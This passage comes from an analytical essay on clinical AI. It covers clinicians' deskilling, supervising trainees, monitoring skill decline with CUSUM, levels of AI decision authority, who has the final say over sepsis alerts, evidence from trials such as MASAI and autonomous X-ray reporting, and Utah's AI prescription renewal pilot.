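A training programme can keep AI away from beginners until they show they can do the task alone, which should prevent never-skilling. In the European vote, 93% agreed that clinicians who use AI in endoscopy need basic competence in standard procedures. But Mori and colleagues make no recommendation on whether trainees should start using AI immediately or after learning the basics, because the evidence is too limited. *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of US doctors training in gastroenterology, suggests that trainees try the software in simulation before using it on patients, start their colonoscopies without it, and use it more often as their skills develop. They would also have to meet a clear benchmark for finding polyps unaided.

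Such a benchmark is hard to apply when a trainee has done few cases. Guidelines recommend an ADR of at least 25%. If a trainee finds adenomas in 25 of her first 100 patients, her true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%. Her supervisor would need several hundred cases, or some other test, to tell whether she is ready.

There is also some evidence against waiting. Orzeszko and colleagues examined the first 1,000 independent colonoscopies by each of six doctors, all done without AI. The three who had trained with detection software had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The first group also found sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%, and took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although the times were missing for 38% of the examinations. The researchers suggest that these doctors learned to examine the bowel thoroughly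 because of the software's frequent alerts. Three doctors in each group are too few for a firm conclusion.

Pedersen and colleagues would give the software to trainees and early-career endoscopists first, because the less experienced doctors in their trial were the ones who found more polyps with it. Their advice is sensible for today's patients, but the trial included no complete beginners, for whom a short delay is probably safer. The patient loses little from the delay, because a supervisor watches the same screen during a beginner's first examinations and can point out a growth the trainee misses.

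### Questions from a supervisor

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025) describes a way for supervisors to ask trainees how they used AI. The supervisor asks for the diagnosis and how the trainee and the AI arrived at it, then for the evidence behind it, including evidence that the tool is reliable for this kind of question. The supervisor then gives feedback, teaches what was missing, and recommends how the trainee should use AI next time.

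Suppose a resident reports that a chatbot ranks migraine first for a patient with a headache. Her supervisor asks what she thought before she opened the chatbot, what she typed, and which finding would make migraine unlikely. She realises that the patient's stiff neck, which she noticed but did not enter, points to meningitis. If the supervisor had asked only for the diagnosis, he might have corrected it without discovering how she went wrong.

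This method should preserve clinical reasoning, because the trainee has to do the thinking that a finished answer would let her skip. It fits the learning experiments in which people who asked AI for explanations did better than those who asked for solutions. However, Abdulnour and colleagues only proposed the method and did not test whether trainees taught this way reason better without AI. El Tarhouny and Farghaly point out that trainees often know the tools better than their teachers do. This may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, since the supervisor in the example needed to know about meningitis more than about chatbots. Lack of time may be harder to overcome, because the conversation takes several minutes that staff on a busy ward may not have.

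### Choosing which skills to keep

No department can practise every skill. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo he hoped that awareness of deskilling would prompt people to consider which skills they want to maintain and which they are willing to hand over to AI. To choose, a department could list the tasks that its AI performs and ask how often a clinician might have to do each task without AI at short notice, and whether she needs the skill to notice the AI's mistakes. It should also ask whether her ordinary work still gives her practice. Practice time should go first to the skills that she needs but no longer uses.

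Automatic measurement is already common in heart ultrasound, for example. One standard measurement is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026) reports that human observers' measurements of it can vary by up to 14%, and that AI can reduce that variation. However, the software needs more correction on poor images. Staff could therefore stop measuring clear images by hand sooner than they could stop judging whether an image is clear.

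| Skill | Why a clinician may still need it | Reasonable choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering the camera and exposing every fold of the bowel | The software can only mark what she brings into view. | Keep it. Every colonoscopy still provides practice. |
| Searching the bowel wall for growths | The software may be off or may miss one. | Keep it through unaided cases. |
| Recognising sessile serrated lesions | Trials disagree about how much the software helps with these. | Keep it, with recorded examples because the lesions are uncommon. |
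| Judging whether a heart image is good enough to measure | Automatic measurements need more correction on poor images. | Keep it for everyone who does the scans. |
| Measuring clear heart images by hand | Someone has to check the software and replace it during a failure. | Let most staff stop, and keep a few in practice. |

The table is only an illustration, and a small hospital with one ultrasound specialist on duty might choose differently. But it shows why teaching clinicians about AI isn't enough. Bennett and colleagues respond to the risk of deskilling mainly with education in data, interpreting AI models and quality assurance. These subjects are worthwhile, but studying them gives clinicians no practice in obtaining or reading an image.

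A department should also assume that it can't quickly recover a skill it has lost. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, told Lenharo about accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when they lost it, found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. If most of the ultrasound staff stop measuring by hand, the hospital needs to know in advance which scans it would postpone during a system failure and who would do the urgent ones.

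### Manual flying as a precedent

Airlines faced this problem earlier, when autopilots took over most of each flight. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in a safety alert that manual handling errors had increased, and encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. They must also use simulators to practise flying manually at low speed and with unreliable airspeed readings. Aviation therefore already combines practice without automation, minimum activity requirements and simulated failures.

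The requirement of three landings in 90 days gives little indication of how much of each flight a pilot controls by hand. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did, which suggests that a long career gives limited protection against losing this skill. However, the pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, and the two groups flew different aircraft.

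Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is discouraging for medicine, where AI mostly takes over perception and reasoning. An endoscopist who uses AI may get worse at spotting growths even if she keeps her manual skill.

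The comparison between pilots and endoscopists fails in several ways. When a pilot flies by hand in good weather, a second pilot monitors the instruments and either of them can switch the autopilot back on within seconds, so passengers face almost no extra risk. The pilot also sees any deviation on the instruments at once, whereas an endoscopist who misses a growth with the software off usually doesn't find out, and the growth stays in the patient. Simulators reproduce a cockpit far better than they reproduce the variety of human bowels, and airline pilots take regular practical tests, which few doctors face after they qualify. Even in aviation, nobody has tested experimentally whether the rules prevent accidents, because accidents are too rare.

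### Detecting a decline with CUSUM

Departments need a way to tell whether skills are declining despite their efforts to preserve them. Mori and colleagues advise departments to track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. They add that departments might need a period without the AI to see its effect on the endoscopists themselves, and may consider withdrawing a system that has unwanted consequences. Because the software can mask a decline, the most useful record covers only a doctor's unaided colonoscopies.

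A department can apply CUSUM, the running score from the Japanese study, to that record. Suppose a doctor has had an unaided ADR of 28%, and her department wants to know if it falls to 22%. After each colonoscopy, the score changes according to how much more likely the result would be at 22% than at 28%, expressed as a logarithm:

adenoma found: ln(0.22 / 0.28) = −0.241

no adenoma found: ln(0.78 / 0.72) = +0.080

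The score starts at zero and never goes below it, so that earlier good results cannot offset later poor ones. If the doctor finds no adenoma in her first four patients, the score rises to 0.32. If she finds one in the fifth, it falls to 0.08.

As long as her true rate is 28%, the score loses about 0.010 per case on average and keeps returning to zero. If her rate falls to 22%, the average change becomes

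0.22 × (−0.241) + 0.78 × 0.080 ≈ +0.009

The department's alarm goes off when the score reaches 3. At an average rise of 0.009 per case, that would take roughly 300 colonoscopies, but the actual average is around 240 because the score can't fall below zero. A doctor who stayed at 28% would trigger a false alarm about once in 1,800 cases. With the alarm set at 2, the department would detect the decline after about 130 cases, but it would get a false alarm about once in 500.

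These numbers are a serious problem for clinicians with few cases. A doctor who does 300 colonoscopies a year, one in ten of them unaided, adds only 30 cases a year to her score. At that rate, it would take about eight years to detect a one-fifth fall in her unaided detections. Comparing two periods is no easier. In the Norwegian trial, one experienced endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 36.1% of 216 patients before getting the software and in 28.5% of 260 patients after losing it, and even that difference could be due to chance.

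A change in the mix of patients a doctor sees can also set off the alarm. In the first two phases of that trial, doctors found such a polyp in 56% of patients having a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. An endoscopist who took on more patients with inflammatory bowel disease would seem to be getting worse. The department can correct for this by basing each change in the score on the rate expected for that type of patient.

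A doctor with few cases is better assessed with a different test. Her department can combine everyone's unaided colonoscopies into a single score, which would quickly reveal a decline shared by all the doctors but could miss a decline in only one. Or it can show her recorded videos in which any growths have already been identified. She can judge a hundred in an afternoon, and each video that contains a growth shows whether she can see it. Readers in the UK's breast screening programme already take such tests with difficult mammograms, in a scheme called PERFORMS. Because people look harder when they know they are being tested, a poor result is good evidence of lost skill, but a good result does not show that she pays the same attention in routine work.

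### What practice costs patients

When doctors practise with the AI turned off, they may miss a growth that it could have helped them find. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the software raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. At that rate, for every 100 colonoscopies done without the software, doctors would find adenomas in eight fewer patients. They would also find about 20 fewer adenomas in total.

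How much harm this does is uncertain. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of 28 trials attributed the software's gain in detection mainly to very small growths. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* notes that no trial has reported whether patients examined with the software later have fewer bowel cancers or deaths. Corley and colleagues found in 2014 that each additional percentage point in a doctor's ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer before the next colonoscopy. But those doctors worked without AI, and the tiny growths that the software helps find may matter less than those that careful doctors find and careless ones miss.

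Finding more growths can also subject patients to more follow-up procedures. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 1,356 participants in Taiwan, where the endoscopists already had high detection rates. The software increased detection significantly only among participants who had tested positive for blood in their stool. The increase came from very small adenomas and meant more frequent follow-up colonoscopies under US guidelines.

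The loss to patients also depends on the doctor's experience. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, experienced endoscopists had an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers more than 17,000 colonoscopies in routine practice. The ADR was 29.5% with the software and 27.3% without it, and the software made no difference to the detection of advanced adenomas. But it clearly helped the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial. Patients therefore lose least from AI-off sessions when their doctor is experienced and most when their doctor is a beginner, but beginners probably need the practice more.

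The case for accepting the loss resembles the case for teaching hospitals. Some of today's patients bear a small extra risk so that later patients will have a doctor who can manage when the software fails. The argument depends on how many detections are lost during practice and how many are recovered during failures. As a rough example, suppose that out of every 100 colonoscopies a doctor does ten as practice with the software off and two during unplanned failures, and that the practice prevents a six-point fall in her unaided ADR. If the software raises her ADR by eight points, the practice sessions lose 0.8 detections, while her better performance during the failures recovers only 0.12.

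The sessions can make up the remaining lost detections only by improving the other 88 colonoscopies, which she does with the software on. Her ADR in those would have to be about 0.8 points higher than without the practice. This is plausible if unaided searching keeps her alert to growths that the software misses, but nobody has measured it. If the software raises her ADR by only 0.7 points, as in the trial with experienced endoscopists, the sessions lose 0.07 detections, and their benefit during failures would be enough to justify them. All of this assumes that the practice maintains her skill. A hospital that asks patients to accept a lower chance of detection should tell them so, and should check whether its doctors are keeping their skills.

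Some alternatives would give the doctor practice without removing the software's help altogether. One is AI that comments on how thoroughly she inspects the bowel but leaves the search for growths to her. *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy* (Cold, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomised trials comparing such systems with standard colonoscopy, but that comparison does not show what doctors can do after the feedback stops. Another alternative is to have a nurse watch the software's marks on a second screen and speak up only when the doctor has moved past one.

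The most promising alternative is an independent-first workflow, in which the software runs silently while the doctor inspects a stretch of bowel. When she has finished, it shows her anything it marked that she did not stop to examine, and she goes back to look before moving on. She does the searching herself and finds out what she missed, and the patient still benefits from most of the software's marks. However, repeated returns to earlier stretches could add several minutes to withdrawing the camera, which took the experienced Norwegian endoscopists a median of nine minutes. The software also can't mark a growth behind a fold she never exposed. And a doctor who knows the marks are coming may search less carefully the first time, so a trial would still have to test her without the marks.

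## Which decisions the clinician should keep

Practising without the software is worthwhile only for decisions that clinicians will keep making. So for each kind of decision, a hospital has to determine how much the AI may do by itself and who may overrule it.

### Four levels of authority

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. These range from the person doing everything to the computer acting without the person's input. Four levels are enough for most clinical uses.

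| Level | Clinical example | If the clinician does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI informs | Ward software displays a patient's risk of sepsis as a number. | The patient's care continues as before. |
| The AI recommends | A chatbot suggests heparin for a man with chest pain. | He gets no heparin. |
| The AI acts unless a clinician objects | Software books a blood test for 6 a.m., which the doctor can cancel. | The patient has the test. |
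| The AI acts alone | Software reports a chest X-ray as normal, and no radiologist looks at it. | The report goes out. |

The last column matters most when staff are busy. A doctor who doesn't respond may leave a patient without a needed treatment if the AI only recommends, or let a wrong action through if the AI acts unless she objects. The third level therefore suits actions that do little harm when they are wrong, such as an extra blood test, and is a poor fit for heparin.

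The AI's level on paper can differ from its level in practice. On the night the order screen had already filled in the heparin, the AI was officially only recommending the drug to Dr Reyes, but in effect it acted unless she objected. Review after the fact is also a limited safeguard because the AI has already acted alone, though a doctor who checks yesterday's decisions may spot a pattern of errors or call a patient back.

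The German Medical Association's ethics commission (Zentrale Ethikkommission bei der Bundesärztekammer) says in *Entscheidungsunterstützung ärztlicher Tätigkeit durch Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) that doctors must never hand responsibility for diagnosis or treatment to a system, and that nobody may cross the boundary between supporting a decision and automating it. Yet the paper's legal chapter accepts that systems may replace a doctor's decision if the patient expressly consents. Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025) point out this contradiction in *Clinical Decision Support Systems at the Intersection of Technology and Ethics* and would keep AI in a supporting role throughout. The association's board seems to expect the boundary to move. Its 2025 motion, *Anforderungen an den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz im Gesundheitswesen aus ärztlicher Sicht*, says that AI will support doctors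 in individual tasks and partly take some of them over.

### Who has the final say

The German commission sorts duties into three levels. Doctors are responsible for each patient's diagnosis and treatment. They must learn a system's limits before using it and check whether its recommendations are plausible. They must check more carefully the less they can see of how the system reached its recommendations. Hospitals choose the systems and train their staff. Lawmakers keep the rules up to date, and medical societies cover AI in their guidelines. The commission says doctors must not bear the whole burden of introducing and using AI just because they have final responsibility.

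Ziethmann and colleagues put this division into a table and found several duties assigned to no one. For example, the commission wants continuous maintenance and protection against hacking but does not say clearly who should provide them. Ziethmann and colleagues suggest the manufacturers. Their broader proposal, "multi-actor responsibility", develops an idea from the German Ethics Council. It involves determining who is responsible for what, and by which criteria, at each stage of a system's life, from the collection of training data through testing, certification and clinical use to retraining.

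This would help a hospital find out why a program keeps missing sepsis in a certain group of patients. It is less useful on a night shift, because it treats clinical use as one stage and focuses mainly on doctors. The commission left out support systems for nurses, although on many wards a nurse is the first to see an alert.

An invented case shows what can go wrong. Mr Osei, aged 71, had a bowel operation two days ago. At 2.10 a.m. the ward's software puts his risk of sepsis above the threshold and alerts both the nurse and the resident, a trainee doctor who is covering three wards. The nurse sees that the resident has received the alert and expects him to come, while he sees that she has opened it and expects her to call if anything is wrong.

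At 3 a.m. she finds Mr Osei drowsy and breathing fast, and phones the resident, who is with a bleeding patient. He says most of these alerts are false and asks her to repeat the measurements in an hour. She isn't allowed to order blood tests or antibiotics, and she doesn't know whether she can bypass the resident and call the consultant. The consultant has the final say over Mr Osei's treatment, but he is asleep at home and hasn't heard about the alert. At 5.30 Mr Osei's blood pressure collapses.

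Nobody accepted or rejected the AI advice that night, and the resident may not have broken a rule. Ziethmann and colleagues cite a study of doctors who used a sepsis warning system and regarded it as a competent "second pair of eyes" that helped them decide whom to visit first. A resident who uses alerts this way can reasonably put Mr Osei second, unless his department has told him that an alert requires an examination.

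Delay probably affects patients' outcomes. Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that patients with sepsis at five US hospitals were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the software's alert within three hours. The study was not randomised, so the quick responses may partly reflect better-staffed wards or more obvious cases.

Alerting more people can make it more likely that nobody responds. Suppose a nurse responds to nine out of ten alerts when she is the only one to receive them. If two people receive each alert, and each responds only six times out of ten because the other might, nobody responds in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, compared with 10% when only the nurse was alerted. The ward needs to name one person who must respond and say what everyone else may do.

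| Who | Authority over a sepsis alert at night |
| --- | --- |
| Nurse | Must examine the patient within 15 minutes. May order a fixed set of blood tests and call any doctor, including the consultant. |
| Trainee doctor | May start treatment. May not dismiss an alert that worries the nurse without seeing the patient. |
| Treating doctor (the consultant) | Has the final say over treatment and decides when the nurse and the trainee disagree. |
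| Second reader (here, an intensive care doctor) | Gives an opinion on request, and decides only if nobody can reach the consultant. |
| Department | Sets the alert threshold and names a substitute for a trainee who is busy. |
| Hospital | Chooses the software, provides the staff and training, and can switch the system off. |

This ward lets more people escalate an alert than dismiss one, because an unnecessary examination takes a few minutes, while dismissing a true alert can lead to a patient's death. This causes some needless phone calls at night. If nearly all of the calls are needless, the consultant will stop taking them seriously, so the department also has to monitor its threshold.

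### Autonomy as a means

Deciding which staff member has the final say assumes that one of them should. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), a University of Tübingen article in *Frontiers in Medicine*, gives a six-premise argument that both supports and limits the doctor's final say.

1. Medicine exists to promote the patient's health and well-being, with respect for the patient's wishes and rights.
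2. General rules cannot settle what is best for every patient, because patients differ in their circumstances and in what they want.
3. Doctors therefore need the freedom to depart from general rules, as a means to the goal in premise 1.
4. A means deserves protection only so far as it serves its goal better than the alternatives.
5. If AI demonstrably serves patients better, it is right to use it, even where this limits the doctor's freedom.
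6. Today's AI has gaps, such as unrepresentative training data and missing facts about the patient, and a doctor has to make up for them.

Doctors should therefore keep the final say for now, but they are not entitled to it for its own sake. A patient may refuse a good treatment for a bad reason or for none, because her freedom matters in itself, but a doctor has no similar right to recommend something that makes no medical sense. This argument does not affect a doctor's freedom of conscience, for instance to decline to perform abortions.

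The article adds three conditions for the doctor to have a real final say. She needs enough information about the system and its advice, the competence to weigh that advice and discuss it with the patient, and a setting where she can reject it without pressure from her employer, lack of time or fear of a lawsuit. Without the information or competence, she cannot judge whether the advice suits the patient, so her approval is a formality.

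Premise 2 is a better argument against rigid guidelines than against AI. A guideline gives everyone over 65 the same advice, but a model that takes in hundreds of details about each patient can give them different advice. The doctor's advantage is then limited to knowing the patient's wishes and facts that the model lacks.

There is also a tension in how the article applies premise 4. It says a doctor may not ignore a system that has proved better, but may reject its advice in a particular case if she has reasons to think it is not the best for that patient. By the article's own standard, this permission, too, has to benefit patients. Research on clinical and statistical prediction suggests that doctors' reasons for departing from the advice can be wrong more often than right. If they are, patients would do better if doctors could depart from it only for certain kinds of reason, such as a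 fact missing from the record.

Comparing doctors and AI at a single point in time can also mislead, because it leaves out deskilling and the never-skilling that the Zentrale Ethikkommission warned of. A hospital should account for both when deciding which arrangement serves patients better.

### When the final say lowers accuracy

Premises 5 and 6 are empirical, and some of the evidence is uncomfortable for doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A random half could use a chatbot as well as their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of two points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher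 than the physicians without it, although that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

The physicians who had the chatbot could have done about as well as the chatbot did by copying its answers. Either they rejected good answers, or they asked questions that did not produce them. Only the first would be a reason against giving physicians the final say, and the trial's main results don't distinguish between the two.

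*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) removes that doubt, because the radiologists in its experiment saw the AI's probabilities next to each chest X-ray without having to ask. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. They gave their own impressions too much weight and treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Information about the patient's history did help them. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

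The pattern goes beyond medicine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

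All three cover technology that is now outdated. Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023, and the meta-analysis covers experiments published up to the middle of that year. Newer results for humans and AI working together are more favourable. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), a randomised trial by much of the same team, 92 physicians made treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about as high as GPT-4 alone.

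But doctors using AI still did worse than the AI alone in two experiments from 2026, the one with CORA in dermatology and the one with eardrum images. Tanner also mentions a Harvard-led study from 2026 in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians in emergency-room triage, recommending tests and managing cases. That model dates from 2024, so the study probably understates how well current models would compare with physicians.

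### What the comparisons leave out

In a written case, somebody has already talked to the patient, examined him and decided which facts to include. This favours the AI, which can do none of that at the bedside. A write-up of Mr Abbott's case would have included the blood pressures that Dr Reyes thought of measuring, and a chatbot given that write-up would probably have suggested the torn aorta. This is a good reason to keep a clinician in charge of gathering the facts, but it is weaker evidence about who should interpret them once they are in the record.

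Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. For some of the clinicians, an AI system commented on their notes during the visit, and they decided how to respond. Doctors who reviewed the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the system. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study. The results show that AI advice can help with real patients, but because the AI never decided alone, they cannot show whether giving clinicians the final say reduced or increased errors.

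A different reply concerns patients' wishes, such as those of the 84-year-old woman who preferred one good year at home to surgery. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* describes the doctor's task as combining medical judgement with the patient's preferences. The German commission warns of "computer paternalism" if automated recommendations bypass the patient's informed decision.

This reply is convincing for decisions that involve a choice between different kinds of life. It doesn't apply to whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. It also supports the patient's authority more than the doctor's. The patient needs someone who can explain the options and listen, and that person doesn't need to have read the X-ray herself.

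### Dividing the cases

If doctors and AI are good at different cases, a hospital can give each case to one of them instead of having the doctor check everything. Suppose the AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 X-rays and misreads 2% of those and 20% of the other 400. A radiologist working alone would misread 8% of the first group and 12% of the second.

| Who reads the X-rays | Errors in the 600 | Errors in the 400 | Total |
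| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI reads all | 12 | 80 | 92 |
| Radiologist reads all | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| AI reads the 600, radiologist the 400 | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how dividing the cases can be more accurate than using either the AI or the radiologist alone, even when their overall accuracy is almost the same. The benefit depends on the AI being confident mainly in cases it reads correctly. If it misread 8% of the 600 instead of 2%, the division would be no better than leaving everything to the radiologist.

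Sweden has tested a cautious version in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, those scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. It never cleared a woman by itself, but its score determined how many radiologists read her mammogram.

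In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening did not detect and that are found before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, or about 82 and 93 women.

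The 12% fall could easily be due to chance, since the ratio of 0.88 had a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial did establish that the new arrangement was not much worse. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, is just below that limit.

The other results are more encouraging. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. The radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that this could free radiologists for other tasks and perhaps shorten waiting times. The lighter workload is valuable because, as Theo Zanos of the US hospital group Northwell Health told Tanner, hospitals have too few radiologists.

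MASAI is stronger evidence than any of the reader experiments because it measured what happened to patients under the whole arrangement. If some radiologists looked less carefully at images with a low score, the results already reflect any cancers they missed as a result. But the trial does not show that a hospital could leave low-scoring mammograms unread.

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for a program that reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist when it calculates that an abnormality is sufficiently unlikely. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested such a program on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The program flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones.

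It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays by itself, about one in twelve. Ten of those 130 were abnormal, but only one had a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays. A program this cautious does little harm, but it also doesn't save much work. It would clear a larger share of X-rays at a clinic with healthier patients.

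### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot meant to hand a whole class of decisions, prescription renewals, to AI in stages. A patient chooses a drug from a list of earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions. If the AI, made by the company Doctronic, approves the renewal, the prescription goes to a pharmacy. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to a patient's treatment.

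In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor reviews every decision before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors would review decisions afterwards. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) describes the planned end state, in which the AI renews prescriptions alone unless it refers a case to a doctor. The pilot would move from the second level of authority to the fourth. To make the pilot possible, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

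In April a majority of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board had not been consulted, and that some members objected to renewals by a company that had not seen the patient. They also learned that doctors cannot opt out, because the patient decides whether to use the service. The doctor who first prescribed a drug therefore has no say over whether the AI renews it. The state refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that a licensed doctor was reviewing every decision. That is a good defence of the first phase, but doctors will not review every decision in the second.

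Results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the doctors considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. So per 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a doctor disagreed with and sent about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

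A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong. In its update after about three months, the state's AI office said Doctronic had rated none of the reported disagreements as more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and saw what the AI had proposed, so automation bias may have led them to agree with it more often. The state has started an independent review.

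Agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctor would be weak evidence even if the reviewers were independent. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients may mention a headache or a rash when they come for a renewal, and the clinician must then judge whether the drug is the cause. If the AI never asks about the rash, the reviewing doctor won't hear about it and will agree with the AI.

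The AI's renewals should be compared with ordinary renewals, many of which involve no examination. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should need access to the patient's existing health record, and compared this with the information US clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. Access to the record would help the AI check for drug interactions, but the record will not include a rash that appeared last week.

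The plan to review the first 250 patients also offers less assurance than it may seem to. If the doctors found no serious errors in those cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

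### Matching the level to the decision

The level of authority should depend on how well the arrangement has been tested, how much harm a wrong action does before anyone can reverse it, and whether the answer depends on facts or wishes that only a person is likely to find out.

| Decision | Reasonable level for now | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many radiologists read a mammogram | The AI acts alone. | A large trial tested this, and a radiologist still reads every image. |
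| Whether a chest X-ray is clearly normal | The AI acts alone, in departments that check a sample. | Critical misses were rare, but the evidence comes from past images. |
| Whether to take blood after a sepsis alert | The AI acts unless the nurse objects. | Delay can be dangerous, and an unnecessary test does little harm. |
| Whether to renew a blood pressure drug | The AI recommends. | Nobody independent has yet published how often it is wrong. |
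| Whether a woman of 84 should have surgery | The AI informs. | The answer depends on what she wants from her remaining years. |

Dividing the work also changes which cases clinicians see. If software reports the clearly normal X-rays, radiologists see a larger share of abnormal ones, and trainees see fewer of the ordinary images that teach them how much healthy chests vary. A department can counter this by sending a random sample of the AI's cases to its own staff, mixed in with their other work and without the AI's report. Their readings would show how often the AI is wrong, and the department would keep some ability to take the work back.

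## Making the final say effective in daily work

A hospital can give its doctors the final say over an AI system's recommendations and find a year later that the doctors accept nearly all of them. This may be because the advice is good, but the doctors may also have stopped checking it, in which case their approval no longer protects patients.

### How approval becomes routine

Suppose a doctor has two hours to answer 80 recommendations about her patients' drugs. Accepting one takes ten seconds, and checking it against the patient's record takes another three minutes. Even if she does nothing else, she has time to check only 35. She has the final say on all 80, but she has to rely on the AI for the other 45.

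The way the hospital records her decisions can further reduce the number of checks she has time for. If each override needs a written explanation that takes two minutes, three explanations take as much time as two checks. Accepting needs no explanation, so when she is unsure, accepting is the quickest choice and the one nobody will ask her about. If her department counts how many recommendations she clears per hour, careful checking makes her look slow.

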